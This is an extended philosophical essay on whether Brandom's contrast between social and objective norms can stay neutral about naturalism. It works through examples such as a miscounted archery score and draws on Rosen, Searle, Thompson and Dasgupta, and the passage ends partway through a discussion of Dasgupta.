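Peregrin's *Inferentialism naturalized*, the plan of a research project that ran from 2020 to 2024, also reads Brandom as an anti-naturalist, but holds that his theory of meaning can shed this "without loss". It takes naturalism to mean that philosophy should be continuous with science, and it doesn't aim to reduce norms to anything else. It proposes to study normative attitudes, such as people's readiness to correct a bad argument, by looking at child development and human evolution.

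They start from Sellars's distinction between rules about what somebody ought to do and rules about how things ought to be. Only someone who understands a rule of the first kind can obey it. But parents who think that children ought to call red things "red" can train a child to do so before she understands any rule, and when she does understand it, she will train others. This explains how norms pass from people who have them to people who don't, but not how Emma, who had no parents of that kind, could have held John to one commitment and not another. The project's hypothesis about the origin of norms is that humans evolved a tendency to adopt normative attitudes. Testing this requires a way to tell from a creature's behaviour whether it is treating something as wrong or merely dislikes it.

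### Naturalism about speakers

It may help to use the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between naturalism about objects and naturalism about subjects, meaning the people who speak. An object naturalist who hears the villagers call a greeting "correct" asks what the word stands for in the world described by science. She may answer that it stands for a pattern of responses, or for nothing. A subject naturalist asks how creatures like the villagers came to use the word and what they do with it. Her answer needn't mention a property of correctness.

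Price, in *Two Readings of Representationalism*, argues that object naturalists depend on the theory that our statements stand for bits of the world. This theory is a scientific hypothesis like any other. If a good science of language showed it to be false, we would have to give up the object naturalist's search on scientific grounds. What remained would still be naturalism, but about speakers. Knowles (2026) explains that, on this approach, questions about what norms really are lose their point once we give up the idea that words must stand for things. Knowles adds that Rorty, Brandom's teacher, was sympathetic to this kind of naturalism and connected it with his own, which he drew from Dewey and Darwin.

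Price's distinction explains how Brandom can grant that every utterance has causes and still refuse to look for norms among the objects of science. But it doesn't by itself make his position neutral. A subject naturalist has to describe what the villagers are doing, and she faces the same dilemma in choosing her words. If she reports only that a mother frowned and moved her son's arm, she leaves out that the mother was correcting him, but if she calls it a correction, a non-naturalist will ask whether she is still using the language of science.

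In 2020 Brandom proposed to stay agnostic about whether the vocabulary in which we describe our practices has to be naturalistic. A philosopher can then follow Price in explaining talk of norms by what speakers do, without first deciding whether words like "correct" and "commitment" may appear in the explanation. Brandom's agnosticism fits a statement in *Making It Explicit*, where he says only that he doesn't try to eliminate normative vocabulary, and leaves open whether somebody else might succeed. It fits less well with his claim in the same book that talk of people's actual attitudes can't replace talk of statuses.

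Agnosticism is closer to neutrality than anything in the 1979 paper, because an agnostic doesn't have to tell both sides that they share a mistake. It also achieves much less, because it leaves their disagreement unresolved. If someone could say in natural terms what makes the mother's frown a correction, the naturalist would be right, at least about greetings. Meanwhile, an agnostic can still say that she corrected her son.

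## Can a whole community be wrong about its own practices?

On Brandom's 1979 account, a mother who moves her son's arm may be mistaken about how people in the village greet one another, but the villagers as a whole can't be, because the correct gestures are whatever they treat as correct.

A whole community cannot, it seems, be wrong about a practice as simple as a greeting. A bridge may fall even if every builder in the village agrees that it will hold, but nothing comparable could show the villagers that they had all been greeting one another with the wrong hand. If they switched to the left hand tomorrow, a visitor who insisted that the right was still correct would be wrong, because the custom would have changed.

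A whole community, it seems, can be wrong about a greeting when the greeting depends on something else. Fossen points out in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* that greetings often depend on social rank. Suppose villagers kneel to bishops and to nobody else. An actor arrives in a bishop's robes, everyone kneels, and he leaves the next day without anyone finding out. The villagers all treated kneeling to him as correct, but by their own rule it was a mistake.

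### A score that nobody checked

Suppose the village holds an archery contest. An arrow scores 9, 7, 5, 3 or 1, depending on which ring it hits, and whoever has the highest total after six arrows wins a cup. Anna's arrows score 9, 7, 7, 5, 5 and 3, which makes 36. Ben's score 9, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which makes 34. But the scorer announces that Ben has 37, everyone else adds up the figures carelessly and agrees, and Ben takes the cup home. Nobody ever notices the mistake, even though 37 is an impossible total, since six odd numbers always add up to an even number.

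The villagers treated 37 as Ben's correct score. If correctness consists in how the community responds, 37 was his correct score. But nearly anyone would say the villagers had made a mistake, and the villagers would agree if somebody pointed it out.

Brandom might appeal to this last fact. His definition covers how a community *would* respond as well as how it does, so perhaps the correct score is the one the villagers would accept after a careful count. That gives the right answer but changes the account. A community's hypothetical response fills a gap when nobody notices a greeting, but here the villagers did respond, and Brandom would have to overrule their actual response in favour of one they would have given in other conditions. They might also have announced a different score after the harvest supper, and nobody thinks that would have made that score correct. Their response after a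 careful count seems to be the relevant one because they would be more likely to find out what the arrows were worth.

Some mistakes would remain even if everyone recounted. Suppose the villagers all learned arithmetic from a chart with a misprint, and confidently add 9 and 7 to get 17. Suppose they also regard counting pebbles as a way to check sums, and would count 16 if they laid out nine pebbles and seven more. Then two of their own methods conflict, and they can't be right about both, even if nobody ever tries the pebbles on this sum. Their methods would conflict even if one said that they aren't really adding.

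The score of 37 is a mistake because the villagers had accepted a rule that connects an archer's score with where the arrows land, so they could no longer choose each score freely. The philosopher Brian Epstein has separate terms for making a rule and meeting it, and *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* applies them to money. On the American philosopher John Searle's account, people in the United States collectively accept a rule that certain bills are money. Their acceptance "anchors" the rule, but the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's issuing of a particular bill "grounds" the fact that it is money. A perfect forgery is therefore not money, even if every shopkeeper who handles it thinks it is. Similarly, the villagers' acceptance anchors the scoring rule, while the arrows ground the score. Brandom's 1979 definition relies on the community's response for both anchoring and grounding.

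The villagers may still settle who won. Many sports set a time limit for protests, after which a result stands even if somebody finds an error. Smit and Buekens (2023) argue that institutions generally work like this: they restrict when anyone can revise their judgments, and they revise them under regulatory pressure rather than to describe the world more accurately. The facts that institutional judgments pick out will therefore almost inevitably differ from those that our best methods of inquiry pick out. Once the time for protests has passed, Ben is the champion even though he scored 34.

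### What people can fail to know about their own institutions

A community can also be ignorant of social facts about itself. Countries went through recessions before anyone had the concept of a recession. A merchant who blamed a curse for his empty shop may have been living through a recession. Recessions depend on how people spend and hire, but not on whether anyone thinks of them as recessions.

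Muhammad Ali Khalidi distinguishes recessions from two other sorts of social kind. Money couldn't exist unless people had attitudes towards money, but a particular coin can be money even if no one has an attitude towards that coin. For prime ministers, people must also accept each one as prime minister.

A recession is therefore objective by Brandom's definition. This needn't be a problem for him, because a country in recession hasn't broken a rule. Institutions such as money are a harder case, because they do have rules.

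In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) argues that our institutions depend on our beliefs and intentions in ways that protect us from certain kinds of ignorance and error about them. For example, the villagers presumably couldn't all be wrong that the highest total wins the cup, since only their acceptance makes this the rule. In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, Guala (2010) criticises the view that we can't possibly be wrong about some features of institutions. Philosophers base this view on the theory of collective intentionality, which explains institutions by attitudes that people hold jointly, but Guala says it doesn't follow from that theory. He also argues that the view fails for money, the supposed paradigm case.

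Suppose some islanders all say that their banknotes are money because the bank will exchange them for gold. The vault has been empty for a century, but nobody has asked for gold in that time, and the notes still buy bread. It is more natural to say that the islanders have money and are all wrong about what makes it money than to say that they have had no money for a hundred years.

Brandom could accept this example more easily than a philosopher who thinks institutions depend on beliefs. He thinks people can take something to be money just by trading with it, whatever they say about it. But the perfect forgery is a problem for him too, because the shopkeepers do trade with it.

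The "whatever they take it to be" definition therefore fits some social facts much better than others:

| Social fact | What the community settles | Can all its members be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Which hand to greet with | The whole matter | No, if nothing else bears on it |
| Who is the archery champion | The rule and the award | Not once the award is final |
| What Ben scored | The rule | Yes |
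| Whether a banknote is genuine | The rule | Yes |
| Whether there is a recession | Nothing, although its behaviour causes the recession | Yes, even without having the concept |

Bottazzi and Ferrario suggest in *Appearance Counting as Reality?* that a sort of misunderstanding among the people involved in an institution may even help to keep it stable. For example, the islanders' notes may hold their value only because everyone is wrong about the vault.

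### Wright and McDowell

A philosopher might accept all this about scores and banknotes but still think that a community can't be wrong about the most basic uses of its words. In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), the British philosopher Crispin Wright found such a view in Wittgenstein. On this view, someone who calls a lemon blue is wrong because she disagrees with other speakers. But if all the speakers agree, there is no further standard by which they could be wrong.

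John McDowell objected to Wright's view in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984). We ordinarily think that learning what a word means commits us to using it in certain ways, and McDowell compares this commitment to a contract. If I have understood "yellow", then whether I ought to call a new lemon yellow depends on what the word means and what the lemon is like, and was settled before anybody looked at the lemon. Wright keeps something of this idea for individuals, since other people can correct them, but gives it up for the community as a whole.

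McDowell doubts that individuals can be wrong if a whole community cannot be. If there is nothing for a community to be right about, a person who disagrees with everybody else hasn't missed anything that the others got right. She has only done something different, and calling her wrong just means that she is outnumbered. In McDowell's view, this leaves people with the illusion of being subject to norms, because all that remains is behaviour that does or doesn't match other people's, and a feeling of being constrained.

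The archery contest illustrates his objection. Suppose a child in the crowd adds up Ben's score and gets 34. If 37 is correct because everyone else says so, she has made a mistake, even though she is the only person who added correctly.

The objection has less force against Brandom's account of greetings. When a newcomer raises the wrong hand, his mistake seems to be only that he does something different from everyone else. Being different isn't quite enough to make an act wrong, though, since a villager who takes an unusual path to the well isn't making a mistake. But the objection is serious for language, Brandom's main case in 1979, because people use most words to say how things are and not just to fit in with others.

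McDowell holds instead that norms still apply when we can give no further reasons. I may be right to call this lemon yellow even if I can't say why it counts as yellow. On his view, someone who belongs to a practice can hear what other people mean, whereas an outsider might hear only the sounds those people regularly make.

Critics suspect that this brings back platonism about rules, the idea that a rule settles every future step by itself. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes this objection seriously and argues that McDowell misrepresents what Wittgenstein says about rules. It also denies that the only alternative is to read Wittgenstein as making the community the final authority.

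Wright (2007) later returned to the question of how a rule can have requirements that don't depend on our verdicts. He says such questions can seem "both profound and misguided by turns". He considers a deflationary answer, that having such requirements is just part of being a sufficiently general and definite rule, so there is nothing more to explain. He also notes that we have to reconcile what makes claims about a rule true with how we can know them. This is easy for Ben's score, since anyone can find out what the rule requires by adding up six numbers. It is harder for "yellow", where most of us can only look at the lemon.

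### Being correct and being treated as correct

By 1994 Brandom agreed that giving the community the last word about its concepts was a mistake. In *Making It Explicit*, he argues that if applying a concept correctly were just applying it as the community does, a whole community could never be wrong. As Fossen explains, Brandom also thinks that the community's verdict is often a fiction, because individuals accept, criticise and endorse things, while a community does so only if it has a procedure for reaching an official view, such as a meeting.

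Brandom therefore starts from individuals who keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. He calls this "scorekeeping", though it doesn't involve counting points. Suppose Ben says he scored 37 but also accepts that his arrows scored 9, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Anna, who has now added these up correctly, treats him as committed to having scored 34, because that follows from things he accepts. She distinguishes between the commitments Ben acknowledges and those he has undertaken. Ben can do the same with her. Since Anna has sometimes had to take back what she said, she has to allow that she too may have commitments she hasn't acknowledged.

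People also draw this distinction when they report what others say. Suppose that Clara, one of the judges, points at Anna's arrow and says, "Ben's arrow is in the red." Anna may report that Clara said *that* Ben's arrow was in the red, which gives the claim in words Clara would accept. Or she may report that Clara said *of* Anna's arrow that it was in the red, which gives Anna's own view of what Clara was talking about. Clara might reject this second report until she walked up to the target. Brandom thinks that moving between these two kinds of report is how people can disagree about the same thing instead of talking past each other.

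On this account, each participant has to distinguish what is correct from what somebody treats as correct. Even if everybody treats a claim as correct, any participant can still ask whether they are all wrong, herself included. The participants needn't agree about which claims are correct. Brandom says they share "the structure, not the content". He also denies that there is any point of view above all the participants from which one could settle their disagreements.

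Brandom's account explains what people are doing when they treat a question as one that everybody might get wrong. It is less clear that it explains what makes them wrong. On the afternoon of the contest, nobody draws the distinction about Ben's score. Brandom can say that the villagers had already committed themselves to 34 by accepting the values of the arrows, and that Anna later discovers this commitment rather than creating it. But on his account, the claim that they had committed themselves is also made from somebody's point of view.

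Kiryushchenko (2016), in *The Social and the Real*, finds an ambiguity in Brandom, who says that what is objectively correct goes beyond the assessments of all the members of a community but isn't independent of every perspective. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, argues that Brandom secures only a weak kind of objectivity, and that even this doesn't fit his claim that people's attitudes produce normative statuses.

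This criticism seems too strong if the point is only that every statement comes from some perspective. Statements about galaxies come from perspectives too, and that doesn't make galaxies depend on perspectives. But it does mean that Brandom's account of perspectives can't explain why the answer is 34 without the arrows and some arithmetic.

Kiryushchenko prefers the American philosopher Charles Peirce's view, which connects objective reality with the beliefs that a community of inquirers could reach in the long run. On this view, any actual community can be wrong. But suppose the villagers wipe the score off the slate that night, burn the target and forget where the arrows landed. Ben's score would still have been 34, but inquirers might never find that out, however long they went on.

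### Habermas's doubt

Habermas also doubted that Brandom could get objectivity out of social practice. In his reply, Brandom calls this scepticism understandable and admits there is plenty of room for dispute about whether his account provides "enough objectivity". He says the account combines three things: the difference between attributing a commitment and undertaking one, the difference between being committed to a claim and being entitled to it, and the way seeing and acting leave people with conflicting commitments. A villager who expects a bridge to hold and then watches it fall has to give up one of his commitments, even if all his neighbours shared his expectation.

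Brandom suspects that Habermas misunderstood the order of his explanation. Habermas seems to think that Brandom failed to get objectivity from social practice and therefore had to assume a world of facts already divided up in ways that match our concepts. Brandom replies that he doesn't use facts to explain anything here. He first explains what people do when they hold their claims answerable to how things are, and thinks he can then say there are such facts without assuming much more.

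Habermas looks more directly for friction with the world. Steinberger (2022), in *Habermas, Brandom and the Politics of Pragmatism*, explains that for Habermas we have no direct access to reality in itself, but we can tell when our plans fail, which suggests that something has resisted them. Steinberger finds Brandom's defence against Habermas unconvincing but also unnecessary, because he thinks Brandom's position is very different from Habermas's and better.

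Habermas's other worry, which bears more directly on infallible communities, is that Brandom blurs the difference between finding out how things are and deciding together how to act. When we are trying to find something out, agreement is evidence that we have got it right, but when we are deciding on a common rule, agreement is our aim. The villagers' agreement about Ben's total was misleading evidence, whereas their agreement to award the cup to the highest total made that the rule.

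Brandom accepts that this difference is crucial and says he can draw it. One of Habermas's examples is the expectation that bank employees wear neckties. Brandom says there is a fact about whether they are committed to doing so, but that this fact, unlike the mass of the universe, depends on their practices.

He also says that if I am committed to bringing about some result, I am committed to whatever is necessary for it, whether or not I realise it. A whole community could therefore be mistaken even about rules it has made for itself. Suppose the villagers have committed themselves to giving every archer an equal chance, and the wind always blows harder across one of the two lanes. Then they are committed to having the archers swap lanes or to doing something else about the wind, even if this has never occurred to any of them.

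### The queen's shilling

Philosophers influenced by Hegel have accused Brandom of a kind of social positivism, meaning that he treats existing practices as binding just because they exist. Robert Pippin bases the charge on an example from *Making It Explicit* that Brandom calls simplified and artificial. In eighteenth-century Britain, taking "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer committed a man to military service. Disguised officers offered the coin in taverns to drunk men who had spent all their own money, and the men found out that they had enlisted when they woke up.

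Brandom uses the story to explain how someone can undertake a commitment without knowing it. Pippin objects that most of us would say these men weren't really committed to anything, even though the army treated them as if they were. If a person's commitments depend on what others can appropriately attribute to them, and existing practice determines what is appropriate, then Brandom seems unable to agree with that judgment.

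Fossen answers that a critic can regard the practice as "farcical", meaning that people act as if it creates genuine commitments when, on the critic's interpretation, it doesn't. Perhaps the officers privately think that a man can't enlist by accident and are only pretending otherwise. Brandom holds that any account of what a practice commits people to is an interpretation from some point of view, so he can't treat the army's interpretation as final.

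The case is harder if everyone, including the recruit, sincerely thinks the coin binds him. A critic could still point out that the same people refuse to enforce a sale if the buyer didn't know he was buying anything. They may then be committed to releasing the recruit, just as the villagers were committed to 34. This is a good answer to the charge that Brandom puts existing practices beyond criticism. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks the recruit would be free to go even if nobody had any other commitment that supported releasing him. An outsider could say so, but on Brandom's account no neutral point of view would settle whether she was right.

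### How much of the 1979 contrast survives

*Making It Explicit* retains communal infallibility for some matters. According to Fossen, Brandom says there that it makes no sense to suppose a community could be collectively wrong about its greeting gestures or about who is really married. Fossen thinks this is too simple, and cites the controversy over gay marriage. The example isn't decisive, since many people on both sides agreed about who was legally married and disagreed about who should be able to marry. But Fossen's general point is sound. A community has final authority on a matter only if none of its other commitments bears on it, and people can disagree about whether any of them does.

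By 1994, Brandom had given up the 1979 contrast for concepts, the norms that matter most to him. In 1979, he treated the norms for using words as social, which meant the community decided what they were, and the truth of what people said as objective. If the villagers all called whales fish, what they said could be appropriate but false. In 1994, he treats the correct application of a concept as itself a norm of the practice, and one that everybody might be violating. The villagers who call whales fish are now using the concept incorrectly, by a standard they have bound themselves to. By the 1979 definitions, whether they are using it correctly would be an objective matter.

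In his reply to Habermas, Brandom later distinguishes facts that exist only because of our practices, such as facts about commitments, from facts that don't. Everyone can be wrong about a commitment that exists only because of what they do, just as people can build a maze and all get lost in it. But this later distinction doesn't support the 1979 argument in the same way, because that argument relied on the community having the last word.

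Brandom could still say that whether a community has the last word about something depends partly on what its members do. The villagers could abolish the scoring rule and let the crowd shout whatever number it liked for each archer. Ben's 37 would then be beyond criticism, though his six arrows would still add up to 34.

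## Are social facts objective for someone who studies them from outside?

The villagers may decide among themselves which hand to greet with, but an anthropologist who has just arrived has to find out. If they use the right hand and she reports that they use the left, she is wrong in the same way as if she had misreported the depth of their well. She can also find out which jokes they think are funny.

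In *Objectivity and Modern Idealism* (1994), Gideon Rosen often used an anthropologist's point of view to question whether facts that depend on people's responses are any less objective than other facts. If Rosen is right, Brandom's contrast between the social and the objective would still hold as a definition, but it might not matter much.

### Facts about what people would do

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if things have it because of how they affect certain creatures. According to *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), accounts of this kind usually identify an attribute like redness or wrongness with a disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions. The correctness of a greeting fits this pattern if correct greetings are the gestures that the villagers are disposed to return.

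Rosen uses the example of constitutionality to consider whether something that depends on what people think can be fully objective. Suppose that a law is constitutional if and only if the nine justices of the Supreme Court would judge it to be so after investigating. As Dunaway explains, Rosen regards what the court would do as a matter of "modal sociology", on a par with how any other animals would respond to a certain stimulus. Dunaway compares it to the fact that a mouse would run away if it saw a cat. If facts about constitutionality just are facts about how the court would rule, Rosen sees no reason to think them any less real.

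Dunaway finds a general argument here:

1. It is an objective fact that constitutionality depends on the court's responses.
2. If that is an objective fact, then whether a law is constitutional is an objective fact too.
3. So whether a law is constitutional is an objective fact.

One could make the same argument about any other supposed sign that a fact is not objective, not just dependence on responses. If the argument always worked, every fact would be objective, and calling a fact objective would no longer distinguish it from other facts.

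The second premise is not true of everything. Suppose Anna and Ben sit on opposite sides of a table, and from Anna's chair the salt is to the right of the pepper. Anyone in the room can work out that the salt is on the right from Anna's chair. But it doesn't follow that the salt is objectively to the right of the pepper, since from Ben's chair it is to the left. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, uses a similar arrangement as an example of something subjective.

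Rosen could reply that the claim about the salt is incomplete until we say whose chair we mean, and that the completed claim is objective. "This gesture is correct here" seems complete already, because "here" indicates whose responses count.

Dunaway also describes a definition of objectivity on which the premise fails. On this definition, a subject is objective if people can reason impeccably about it and still not know the truth. Humour may not be objective in this sense, because anyone who competently judges a joke to be funny knows that it is. But people can know something without knowing that they know it, so it might be an objective fact that they know the joke is funny, even though it is not an objective fact that the joke is funny.

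But Rosen's own reason for the premise is that we can read off the disputed facts "in a mechanical way" from facts that everyone accepts as objective. An anthropologist may find this difficult even with jokes. Dasgupta suggests that cultural norms help determine what is funny, which may be why it makes sense to say "It makes me laugh, but it's not funny". Someone who only counted laughs would get such jokes wrong. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that philosophers who favour response-dependent accounts usually privilege only some of our actual responses, as the naturalist did when she set aside what the villagers do after the harvest supper. If the anthropologist can pick out the right responses only by judging which are appropriate, she isn't reading off the disputed facts mechanically.

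Rosen's argument extends to norms only if norms are nothing more than facts about how people respond. A non-naturalist can deny this and still agree that the anthropologist learns which greetings are correct by watching people's responses. The responses could be evidence of the norm without being the norm itself, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection.

### A subject outside nature

Rosen also offered an explanation of why the contrast between objective facts and facts that depend on us has seemed so important. According to Dasgupta, he traced it to philosophers after Kant, who placed the subject of experience outside the natural world. Rosen called this a "trans-empirical Subject" and distinguished it from the subject that psychologists study. If something outside nature helps make certain facts what they are, those facts are very different from facts that depend on nature alone.

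Rosen thinks the contrast between social and objective facts disappears, or at least loses its significance, if we are "empirical, embodied minds". Our responses are then part of nature, so facts that depend on them are also facts about nature. When greetings depend on villagers, one part of nature depends on another, as when the tides depend on the moon.

Dasgupta, who thinks that objectivity is itself a normative notion, replies that Rosen goes too far. Someone who believes that minds are part of nature can still believe that the division between thinkers and everything else is real, and not just one we happen to draw. Similarly, biologists can think that living and non-living things really differ without putting life outside nature. Rosen's explanation may therefore be right about why some philosophers cared about the contrast, but it doesn't show that nobody else has a reason to care.

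Even if Rosen is right, his explanation concerns naturalism about the mind, the view that minds are part of the natural world. Brandom tried to stay neutral about a different view, naturalism about norms. Someone can hold either view without the other. She might think that minds are nothing more than working brains, but that no fact about nature could imply that we ought to keep our promises. Or she might think that minds are immaterial souls, and that a correct greeting is just one that the souls in a village are disposed to return.

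Fitting into the scientific picture of the world is also different from being objective. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce imagines a simple theory on which goodness is whatever a person approves of. He counts this as moral naturalism, because scientists can study approval, but he doesn't think it makes goodness objective. By Brandom's definition, the theory would not be naturalism. Rosen would ask what the theory's supporters mean by denying that goodness is objective, since it is a fact about the world that people approve of certain things.

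So someone who contrasts social with objective facts because she thinks minds aren't part of nature does take a side on naturalism, specifically naturalism about the mind. Brandom can't give this reason, because he accepts as an ideal that every utterance has a causal explanation. He also doesn't need it, because his definition of "social" doesn't depend on what minds are.

### An angel in Berkeley's world

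Joyce replies to Rosen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective*. He first observes that people can make discoveries about other people's inventions. Someone could discover, for example, that a cook in Australia, not New Zealand, invented the pavlova, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody invented it.

Joyce's main example is a world like the one described by George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that tables and other ordinary objects are ideas in minds. In this world, Fred has an idea of a table and thinks, "There's a table." On Berkeley's view, his thought is true. An angel examines Fred's mind and discovers that he is perceiving a table. Her own thoughts do nothing to bring this about, so she is an anthropologist in Rosen's sense. But Joyce says something has surely gone wrong if even the tables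 in Berkeley's world turn out to be objective.

This is a good argument against treating the possibility of discovery as a sign of objectivity, because an outsider can make discoveries about anything, including things that depend entirely on minds. It is less effective against Rosen's explanation of why the contrast seemed important. Berkeley's minds are not part of nature, so Rosen could agree that the contrast matters in Berkeley's world but deny that it matters in ours.

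Joyce also gives a reason that applies to our world. We can make discoveries about things that depend on minds, just as we can about the chemical composition of Jupiter. But it would be completely misplaced to say that Jupiter's composition depends on minds, so the two still differ, and Joyce thinks the difference may be philosophically significant. Elsewhere he gives the example of a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever we think but would be worth more than $1,000 if we all thought it was.

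For greetings, the difference has practical consequences, none of which requires minds to be outside nature. Villagers who dislike their custom can change it by all greeting one another differently, but if they dislike the taste of their water, they have to dig another well. A visitor who wants to know which hand to use has to find out how the villagers respond, whereas a chemist testing the water can ignore what they think of it.

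We need to be careful about which kind of dependence on minds matters. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objected that if objective facts must be independent of minds, no fact in psychology could be objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007), an earlier version of Joyce's entry, answers that what Mary believes depends on her mind, but our judging that she believes something doesn't make it so. We could all be wrong about what she believes, and most people would accept that she could be wrong about it herself.

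This answer makes the relevant kind of dependence close to Brandom's. It is a social fact that a greeting is correct, because the villagers make it correct by treating it as correct. By the same test, it is an objective fact that they treat it as correct, because an anthropologist doesn't make this true by thinking it. A naturalist will say that the greeting's being correct and the villagers' treating it as correct are the same fact, in which case one fact is both social and objective. To avoid this, Brandom must either deny that they are the same fact or say that the distinction applies to ways of thinking about facts rather than to the facts themselves.

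### Money and pain

A useful criterion would classify greetings in the same way whether or not naturalism is true. The philosopher John Searle offered one in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), where he distinguished two senses of "objective". In the ontological sense, a thing is subjective if it exists only because people experience it or have certain attitudes. Mountains are objective, but pains and money are subjective. In the epistemic sense, a judgment is objective if we can establish whether it is true without relying on anyone's preferences or feelings.

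A claim can be epistemically objective even if it is about something ontologically subjective, as with "I have a pain in my lower back." The reverse is also possible, since "Everest is more beautiful than Mont Blanc" is an epistemically subjective claim about two ontologically objective things. Money depends on people's attitudes, but an accountant can establish how much of it a company has, even if she would like the company to have more.

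In Searle's terms, the anthropologist's claim that greeting with the right hand is correct in the village is epistemically objective, because she can establish it impartially. That doesn't make correct greetings ontologically objective, because there would be none without the villagers' attitudes. A naturalist and a non-naturalist could accept both points. Rosen could too, but he could still ask why ontological objectivity matters if attitudes are as much a part of nature as mountains.

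A villager's claim gets the same result as the anthropologist's. The villager is one of the people whose attitudes make the gesture correct, but she can still judge impartially. If she dislikes the custom, she can set that aside and consider how people respond, counting herself as one villager among several hundred, just as someone counting votes in an election can count her own.

But Searle's criterion doesn't distinguish greetings from pains, since both are ontologically subjective. To call a greeting social and a pain subjective, we have to add whose attitudes each depends on, as Brandom does. The criterion also doesn't help much when people disagree about what they are trying to establish. In the story of the queen's shilling, everyone can find out impartially that the army treats the recruit as bound. Pippin complained that this doesn't settle whether the recruit *is* bound, and an impartial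 inquiry can't settle that until people agree about what would make it true.

### What makes a thought true

Thompson (2025), in *Grounding objectivity*, proposes a criterion for objectivity based on grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. For example, the hills and valleys of Wales ground the fact that Wales is hilly. In her initial version, a thought is objective if its thinker does not ground any essential constituent of its content. A constituent is essential if replacing it could change whether the content is true. Beauty is an essential constituent of "Sarah is beautiful", but not of "Sarah is beautiful or she isn't", which stays true whatever quality replaces beauty.

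Thompson notices a problem with the thought "I have hands". The thinker is part of what makes it true, so it would count as subjective, although it seems as objective as a thought about somebody else's hands. She therefore amends the criterion to mention the thinker's *attitude*. A thought is subjective if the thinker's attitude grounds at least one essential constituent of its content, and objective otherwise. "I have hands" is then objective. "Children have minds" is also objective, even though it is about minds, because the thinker's point of view does nothing to make it true.

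People can agree on this criterion for objectivity and still disagree about which thoughts are objective. Someone who thinks Sarah is beautiful because of her symmetrical features will count "Sarah is beautiful" as an objective thought, while someone who thinks she is beautiful partly because she appears so to the thinker will count it as subjective. Under this criterion, people can also be wrong about subjective matters. Suppose whether a scarf is red depends partly on how it looks to me and partly on how it generally looks to people in my community. My thought that it is red would be subjective, but I would be wrong if the scarf looked brown to everyone else.

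Suppose a villager and a visitor both see a man raise his right hand in greeting, and each thinks, "This gesture is correct here." They mean the same gesture and the same village. On Brandom's 1979 account, the visitor's thought is objective because his attitude is no part of what makes the gesture correct. But the villager's readiness to return the gesture is one of the responses that make it correct, so her attitude partly grounds what she thinks, and her thought is subjective.

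The villager's attitude seems to be part of what makes the gesture correct, even though the gesture would still be correct if she refused to return it. In the same way, a vote for a candidate who wins by a landslide is part of what makes the candidate the winner, although the candidate would have won without it.

The criteria give these results:

| Criterion | When a villager thinks "This gesture is correct here" | When a visitor thinks it |
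|---|---|---|
| Does some community have the last word? (Brandom) | Social | Social |
| Does what the thought is about depend on attitudes? (Searle) | Ontologically subjective | Ontologically subjective |
| Can we establish impartially whether it is true? (Searle) | Epistemically objective | Epistemically objective |
| Does the thinker's attitude help to make it true? (Thompson) | Subjective | Objective |

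### Should the answer depend on who is thinking?

Joyce considers a response to Rosen on which whether a fact depends on the mind is relative to a perspective. "Fred is in pain" might be subjectively true from Fred's perspective and objectively true from ours. Joyce finds this coherent but unattractive, because philosophers have traditionally treated dependence on the mind as absolute.

The case of greetings gives a stronger reason to resist it. Suppose the visitor says that the right hand is correct, and the villager, who has been away for thirty years, says the left. They disagree about a single question, and they can settle it by walking down the street and watching people. It would be strange to call one opinion objective and the other subjective. It would also be strange if the visitor's opinion became subjective when he settled in the village and people began to count his responses,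 although he still believed the same thing for the same reasons.

Thompson could reply that her criterion is meant for thoughts, not for the facts that make them true. It tests whether a thinker's own point of view helps make a thought true, and in this respect the villager differs from the visitor. If the villager starts returning left-handed greetings and persuades her neighbours to join her, she helps change which gesture is correct, while the visitor can only report the change. Brandom and Searle leave out this difference when they classify the greeting without considering who is thinking about it.

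But whether a fact is social shouldn't depend on who is thinking about it. We can get the same answer for every thinker by asking whether the gesture is correct because some community treats it as correct, whether or not the thinker belongs to that community. This keeps Thompson's idea that it matters what makes a thought true, but it is essentially Brandom's definition again. The definition leaves open whether it is an objective fact that the community treats the gesture as correct, so a naturalist and a non-naturalist can both use it and still disagree.

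Thompson also discusses a view that resembles Brandom's more surprising claim, that the difference between the social and the objective is itself social. In the book Thompson is discussing, the philosopher Jessica Leech holds that a thought can be objective only if the thinker takes it to answer to the world. Thompson suggests that this attitude may be part of why the landscape alone grounds the fact that Wales is hilly. Whether a thought counts as objective would then be, in a sense, subjective.

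She denies that this makes the thought itself subjective, because the thinker's attitude helps to explain why the landscape is what matters but doesn't help to make Wales hilly. A defender of Brandom could use the same distinction against the argument Dunaway finds in Rosen. It may be an objective fact that greetings depend on the villagers' responses, without greetings themselves being objective.

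The distinction doesn't address Rosen's point about the responses themselves, which make a greeting correct. The anthropologist can observe those responses just as she can observe the landscape.

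## Is objectivity itself a normative notion?

Dasgupta argues that full objectivity requires more than independence from what anyone thinks, and that part of what it requires is a norm. Wales would be hilly whatever anyone thought about it, but on his view that isn't enough to make "Wales is hilly" a fully objective thought. If he is right, nobody can contrast social facts with fully objective ones and stay neutral about naturalism, because calling anything fully objective implies that there is a norm no natural fact can account for.

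### True, but in the wrong terms

We usually ask whether a judgment is true, but Dasgupta points out that we can also ask whether it uses the right concepts. He imagines two teams of geologists. One reports that all emeralds are green. The other uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" for green things first observed before 2050 and blue things not observed by then. It also uses "gremerald" for emeralds first observed before 2050 and sapphires not observed by then.

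If emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, the report that all gremeralds are grue is just as true as the report that all emeralds are green, but it is a very odd way to study stones. "No emerald is green" is false but uses sensible concepts. Dasgupta says that a judgment "fits" if it uses the right concepts.

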